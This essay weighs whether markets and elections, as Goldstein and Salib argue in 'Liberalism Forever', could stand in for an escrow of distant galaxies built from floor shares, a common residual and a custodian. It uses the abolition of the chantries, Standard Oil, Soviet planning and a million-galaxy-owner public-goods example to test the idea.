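For centuries, people in England endowed chantries, leaving land or money to pay priests to pray for their souls, in many cases forever. By the 1540s there were more than 2,000 of these endowments. A donor who examined them in 1500 would have found many that had kept to their terms for over a century, under different trustees in different towns, and might have concluded that the risks were small and independent. In 1547 Parliament, which now regarded such prayers as superstition, abolished nearly all of the chantries in a single Act and gave their property to the Crown.

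## Would markets and elections make such schemes unnecessary?

Democracies, like the undemocratic Parliament that abolished the chantries, let living people revise the arrangements of the dead. If later generations can buy resources from whoever holds them and vote out policies that fail, they may not need an escrow to protect them from today's mistakes. *Liberalism Forever* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) makes the fullest case for this view, arguing that markets under democratic government are the best way to run the far future, including the settlement of space.

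### How trade might repair a bad first division

Goldstein and Salib compare today's fears about the far future to Karl Marx's fears about industry. Marx saw real pressures towards low wages and concentrated wealth, but wages rose anyway, because property rights encouraged growth and voters built welfare states. They think the worry about "seizers keepers", that whoever seizes resources first will keep them, has the same weakness. Rockefeller and Carnegie had large early leads in oil and steel, yet neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets today. Trade moves resources to the people who value them most, whoever held them first. An owner who hoards a resource gives everyone else a reason to invent a substitute, and a democracy can break up a firm that grows too powerful.

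Standard Oil is an awkward example because trade alone didn't end its dominance. The US Supreme Court ordered its breakup in 1911, and could enforce the order because the company was within reach of American law. An order to break up a holding in Andromeda would take 2.5 million years to arrive, and the owner might be strong enough to ignore it. Substitutes would also be harder to find, since nothing replaces matter and energy in general the way electric light replaced the kerosene that made Rockefeller rich.

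The argument works better inside the solar system, where governments can reach owners. In Forethought's interview *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib doubt that anyone could monopolise the Sun's energy, since newcomers could keep adding collectors. But newcomers could do this only until the good orbits are full, and a party with a four-year head start might fill most of them first.

Goldstein and Salib also object to common ownership and to equal shares for everyone. Common owners have little reason to use a resource well, and when holdings are tiny, any one owner can block a project that needs them all. If a project needs 100 owners and each is 99% likely to agree, it has a 37% chance of going ahead. They conclude that clear, individual, medium-sized holdings tend to perform best, even if people get them by seizing them first.

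Neither objection applies well to galaxies. A common pasture can be overgrazed because everyone may use it, but nobody may use a galaxy in escrow, and each year of disuse loses only about one part in 5 billion. An equal division wouldn't create fragments either. Each person would get two and a half of Ord's 20 billion galaxies and could use a whole one without anyone else's consent. Holdouts would matter much more for the Sun, or for an asteroid that thousands of people owned together.

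### What prices leave out

Trade can repair a bad division only if the people who got too little have something the others want. Suppose the hedonists have seized 90 of 100 galaxies and the religious tradition has 10. The hedonists value their ninetieth galaxy as much as their first, so they won't sell it for anything the tradition can offer. If the tradition also wants as much room as possible, neither side can gain without the other losing, so the division is Pareto efficient, as it would be if the tradition had seized 90.

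Goldstein and Salib rely on a theorem that competitive markets reach Pareto-efficient outcomes under certain conditions, so even a perfect planner couldn't make everyone better off. They also expect AI to make bargaining very easy. In the limiting case, a "Coasean singularity" they take from Shahidi and colleagues, people make every worthwhile bargain and the main question left is who starts with what. Floor shares and residuals help settle who starts with what, so easier bargaining wouldn't replace them.

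Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* says mutually beneficial trade is much less likely between groups whose returns don't diminish. Goldstein and Salib reply that such groups can still specialise. For example, one civilisation might develop probes that reach 50% more galaxies while another doubles the computing it can get from each. If they each start with 50 galaxies and swap inventions, each ends up with the equivalent of 150. Both sides would therefore have a reason to trade, but each would still have half the total, and a value system that owned nothing at the start would get a share only if it had labour or ideas to sell.

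Prices reflect how much people can pay as well as how much they care. If someone with $100 million will give 1% of it for a galaxy, and someone with $10,000 will give half, the first bids $1 million and the second $5,000. Goldstein and Salib accept this and recommend redistributing wealth. They also accept that welfare in the economists' theorems means the satisfaction of preferences. A market that satisfied every owner's preferences perfectly could still produce very little happiness, which is what the hedonists care about.

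Those who can't bid need someone to bid for them. In an example from Ord's *Moral Trade*, Paul doesn't think animals matter morally, but he gives up meat because Victoria will give several hundred dollars a year to fight poverty in return. The animals benefit only because Victoria cares about them and has money. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* concedes that in any compromise, those with more power get more of what they want.

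People who don't exist yet have the same problem. Goldstein and Salib suggest that owners who expect to live for millennia will therefore look after the future. They admit that such owners will mostly prefer investments whose benefits they can keep, although some of those investments, such as new technologies, will help everyone. A long-lived hedonist would have good reason to keep a galaxy usable, but no reason to leave any of it to people whose outlook first appears in 1,000 years.

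Some liberals would see this as a failure by liberal standards. Schmidt (2023), in *The Freedom of Future People*, argues that the reasons for valuing freedom also apply to people in the far future. Schmidt calls this view "long-term liberalism". Goldstein and Salib use the same name for their view, but they defend a set of institutions, while Schmidt defends a goal. Someone who shares that goal could support an escrow because later people would be freer if some choices remained open.

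### The liberal reply

Liberals can answer the complaint about unequal wealth without giving up markets. In theory, a government can reach any efficient outcome it likes by redistributing wealth first and then letting people trade. Goldstein and Salib use an argument from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson to explain why democracies can be trusted to keep redistributing. When revolution threatens, the rich may promise to share their wealth, but the poor expect them to break the promise once the danger passes. Giving the poor the vote makes the promise believable, because the vote is hard to take back.

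Elections on Earth would have less power over settlers who had promised to share distant galaxies. Once the settlers were too far away to tax and strong enough to defend themselves, they could break that promise. Redistribution would therefore have to happen before they left, or the parties would have to hold back some resources to redistribute later.

The record of central allocation is a better argument for markets. Goldstein and Salib point out that the Soviet Union struggled to put labour and capital to their best use, and its economy stagnated and collapsed. They doubt that AI would solve the problem. It could process more information than any human planner, but much of what people know about their work and wants is tacit, and some of it may not exist until they face real prices and choose. Soviet planners also made mistakes that were hard to undo. They diverted the rivers that fed the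 Aral Sea to grow cotton, and most of the sea, once the world's fourth-largest lake, dried up.

This record is a strong argument against a custodian that would choose a use for every galaxy, but a much weaker one against a custodian that only keeps galaxies closed, because that takes far less knowledge. When the release condition is met, the custodian could auction the galaxies and let the buyers decide how to use them. In the interview, Goldstein and Salib suggest that auctions might work better than equal allocation. Holding the auction in 1,000 years would at least let people bid on behalf of outlooks that nobody holds today.

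### Can voters correct the mistakes?

Democracy's main advantage here is that voters don't need to know which policy is best. According to Goldstein and Salib, voters need only notice that things are going badly and remove the people in charge. The losers accept the result because they may win next time, and every policy is provisional. Goldstein and Salib think this advantage will matter more in the far future, when people will be less certain which policies work and long-lived dictators could keep bad ones in place.

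But settling a galaxy has lasting effects. If voters removed a government that had let the hedonists fill one with happy minds, the minds would still be there. If the victims of a mistake couldn't complain, voters might not notice it. Elections work best on mistakes that soon affect voters and whose causes voters can still change. Keeping some galaxies closed would leave more decisions that elections could correct, so the argument from error correction supports an escrow at least as much as it supports early settlement.

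Elections may also stop working. Goldstein and Salib argue that democratic leaders tend to provide public goods because they need the support of about half the voters, and private favours for that many people would be too expensive, while an autocrat can buy off a small group. In the interview, they discuss how AGI could make autocracy more competitive, since a ruler with loyal AI officials and soldiers might not need any human supporters. Such a ruler would also threaten an escrow, unless its custodian could resist.

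### Would waiting be illiberal?

Goldstein and Salib call the long reflection and viatopia "faint-heartedly liberal" because both ideas sound liberal in the abstract but could require illiberal measures in practice. They object to the long reflection on the grounds that an economy growing at 3% a year becomes more than 360 times larger in 200 years, so people could spend those years preparing for such a change only if they first stopped it from happening. They ask whether stopping that growth would mean banning space settlement and AI development.

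An escrow of distant galaxies wouldn't require a ban on ordinary growth, which would be illiberal. If energy use grew by 3% a year for 200 years, people would still be using only about one part in 50 billion of the Sun's output. At that growth rate, they would take roughly 1,000 years from now to use all of it. The objection is much stronger if growth becomes explosive, because people would reach the same limit in about 44 years if energy use doubled every year. Governments would also have to restrict launches throughout the escrow, which would limit freedom, but far less than 200 years of economic stagnation would.

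Goldstein and Salib consider two other ways to understand the long reflection. The first is that it might be what liberal societies have been doing for centuries through debate, elections and markets. If so, Goldstein and Salib ask what its supporters want to add. An escrow would add a way to keep some irreversible choices off the market while the debate went on. The second is that a superintelligent AI might do all the reflecting in an hour. If people rejected its conclusions, society could force them to obey, which would be illiberal, or let the AI argue its case like anyone else, which might change very little. This is a serious problem for any release condition that depends on an AI's verdict. The parties could avoid some of it by agreeing in advance to be bound by the AI's verdict on a narrow question, such as whether a kind of digital mind can suffer.

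Goldstein and Salib object to viatopia with an example in which a small group of well-meaning people could seize power and end democracy. The coup would have a 20% chance of creating a society worth 50% of the physical maximum, while a liberal society would be certain to reach 45%. The coup is worth only 10% on average, but it offers the only chance of reaching the 50% threshold, and they aren't sure which option viatopia's supporters would choose.

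MacAskill's definition classifies a society by its expected value, so a society gambling on a coup worth 10% on average would be much further from viatopia than the liberal one. MacAskill also measures value against the best feasible outcome, which may be well below the physical maximum. If the best feasible outcome were 90% of that maximum or less, the liberal society would already qualify as a viatopia. Still, the example shows that people who care only about passing a threshold may take reckless risks.

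### A million galaxy owners

Even owners who trade freely can all do badly if nobody contributes to the things they all value. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a million people each own a distant galaxy. Each can fill it with simulated copies of themselves or with something everybody values, such as flourishing civilisations. Each owner values copies of themselves 1,000 times as much as the common good, and other people's copies hardly at all.

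If all the owners choose independently, they all make copies, and each owner's result is worth 1. If they all fund the common good, a million galaxies go to it, each worth 0.001 to every owner, so each owner's result is worth 1,000. But an owner who made copies while everyone else contributed would get 1,001. Every owner has this incentive, and if they all act on it, each gets only 1. Forethought calls the common good in this example a moral public good, and credits Milton Friedman with first describing the problem. Friedman, a strong supporter of free markets, wrote in 1962 that people might all be willing to help relieve poverty, provided everyone else did.

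A common residual could solve the problem before anyone owned the galaxies. In the table's example, the owners divide some of the million galaxies among themselves. The rest are the common residual, which a custodian may release only for the common good.

| Share in the residual | Galaxies of copies | Galaxies of the common good | Value to each owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000,000 | 0 | 1 |
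| 10% | 900,000 | 100,000 | 100.9 |
| 70% | 300,000 | 700,000 | 700.3 |
| All | 0 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

The release condition matters as much as the amount. If the custodian eventually divided the 70% into private shares, everyone would make more copies and the value would fall back to 1. A single vote on what to do with the whole 70% avoids this, because no voter can keep a share while the others contribute. Each voter would choose between using it for the common good, worth 700, and using it for more copies, worth 0.7.

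A 70% tax would give the same result if a government could collect it. Forethought favours taxation, combined with widely shared power, because governments have used taxes to fund public goods on a large scale. Taxes also leave no huge pool to seize, and voters can change the rate as they learn. These are good reasons to prefer taxes within the solar system. For distant galaxies, a residual has an advantage because nobody has to take anything back from an owner millions of light-years away. With these numbers, even a residual with a 99% chance of being lost would be worth 7.3 to each owner on average, compared with 1 for dividing everything.

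Assurance contracts, under which people pay only if enough others sign, would avoid compulsion. If everyone must sign, one person can block the deal, but if only 90% must, people can hope that others will pay for them. Forethought models 1,000 people who value the common good at 1% of their private good, and finds that a 90% contract has about a 33% chance of success. With 100 million people, the chance is 99% if they value the common good at 0.1%. If they value it at 0.001%, Forethought puts the chance at 0.001% (its equations give about 0.1%), even though a successful contract would give each person $900 worth of value for every dollar they paid.

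Under the same equations, the contract among the million galaxy owners has about an 81% chance of success, so contracts do better in Forethought's main example than its general pessimism suggests. But in another equilibrium, nobody signs because nobody expects anyone else to. Owners might even change their own values to stop caring about the common good, so that nobody would ask them to pay for it.

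A residual might fill gaps in other voluntary schemes. Foresight Institute's *Dominant Assurance Contracts* explains that such contracts, which typically pay signers a bonus if the deal fails, work when people already know what they want to fund. Quadratic funding matches small donations in a way that rewards broad support. It can help people discover what they want, but someone has to supply the matching money, and a custodian could do so from the residual. People would then show what they valued by giving up some of their own resources, so no central planner would have to guess.

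All these gains depend on how much people value common goods relative to private ones. Forethought thinks people might value private goods thousands, millions or perhaps billions of times as much. If the million owners valued their copies a billion times as much as the common good, 700,000 galaxies of the common good would be worth only 0.0007 galaxies of copies to each of them, and the residual would leave them nearly 70% worse off. The residual helps them only if the number of owners is larger than the factor by which they prefer private goods.

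People may also prefer to cooperate in smaller groups. Forethought describes a nationalist in a world of 10 billion people, a billion of whom share that nationalism. The nationalist values national benefit 100 times as much as the universal good, so joining a billion compatriots is ten times as attractive as joining everyone. Other groups could agree on something bad, such as excessive punishment. So a simple majority shouldn't control the residual, because the hedonists and the religious tradition could outvote the conservationists and call their own project the common good.

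### Parts of an escrow that liberals could adopt

Goldstein and Salib already accept that an ordinary majority should not be able to change certain rules. If every AI system had a vote, whoever bought the most computing power could buy an election. They suggest limiting AI systems' share of the vote, or how fast such systems can reproduce. They think the constitution would probably have to protect many of these rules, and give the Bill of Rights as an example of such protection. A constitution could similarly protect floor shares as property that no majority may take, and could require a supermajority to release the residual.

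Public trusts are an older liberal tool. In 1869 the Illinois legislature gave a railway company more than 1,000 acres of the bed of Lake Michigan along Chicago's waterfront. It later revoked the grant, and in 1892 the US Supreme Court upheld the revocation because the state held the lake bed in trust for the public and had no right to give up control of it. Since 1971, Pennsylvania's constitution has described the state's public natural resources as the common property of all the people, "including generations yet to come", with the state as trustee. An environmental group was able to sue under this clause, although future generations could not, and in 2017 the state's highest court relied on it in ruling that royalties from gas drilling in state forests had to go towards conservation instead of the general budget.

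Liberal governments could also sign a treaty that kept the question open. In *How to make the future better (other than by reducing extinction risk)*, MacAskill suggests pushing for a shared understanding of the Outer Space Treaty that makes grabbing space resources clearly illegal. Forethought has also proposed an explicitly temporary ban on settling space or acquiring its resources. Neither proposal would require voters to agree on what the resources are for. Governments could still auction limited rights to nearby sunlight and asteroids, so markets could allocate what people needed in the meantime.

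The custodian is harder for liberals to accept. They already give independent courts and central banks some power to resist elected politicians, but legislatures can impeach judges and rewrite a central bank's charter. Nobody could dismiss an AI guard in Andromeda that was stronger than everyone around it. A liberal escrow might therefore have no distant guards and rely on governments in the solar system to enforce a law against launching probes. Voters could repeal that law if they decided it was a mistake, but also if they wanted the galaxies for themselves.
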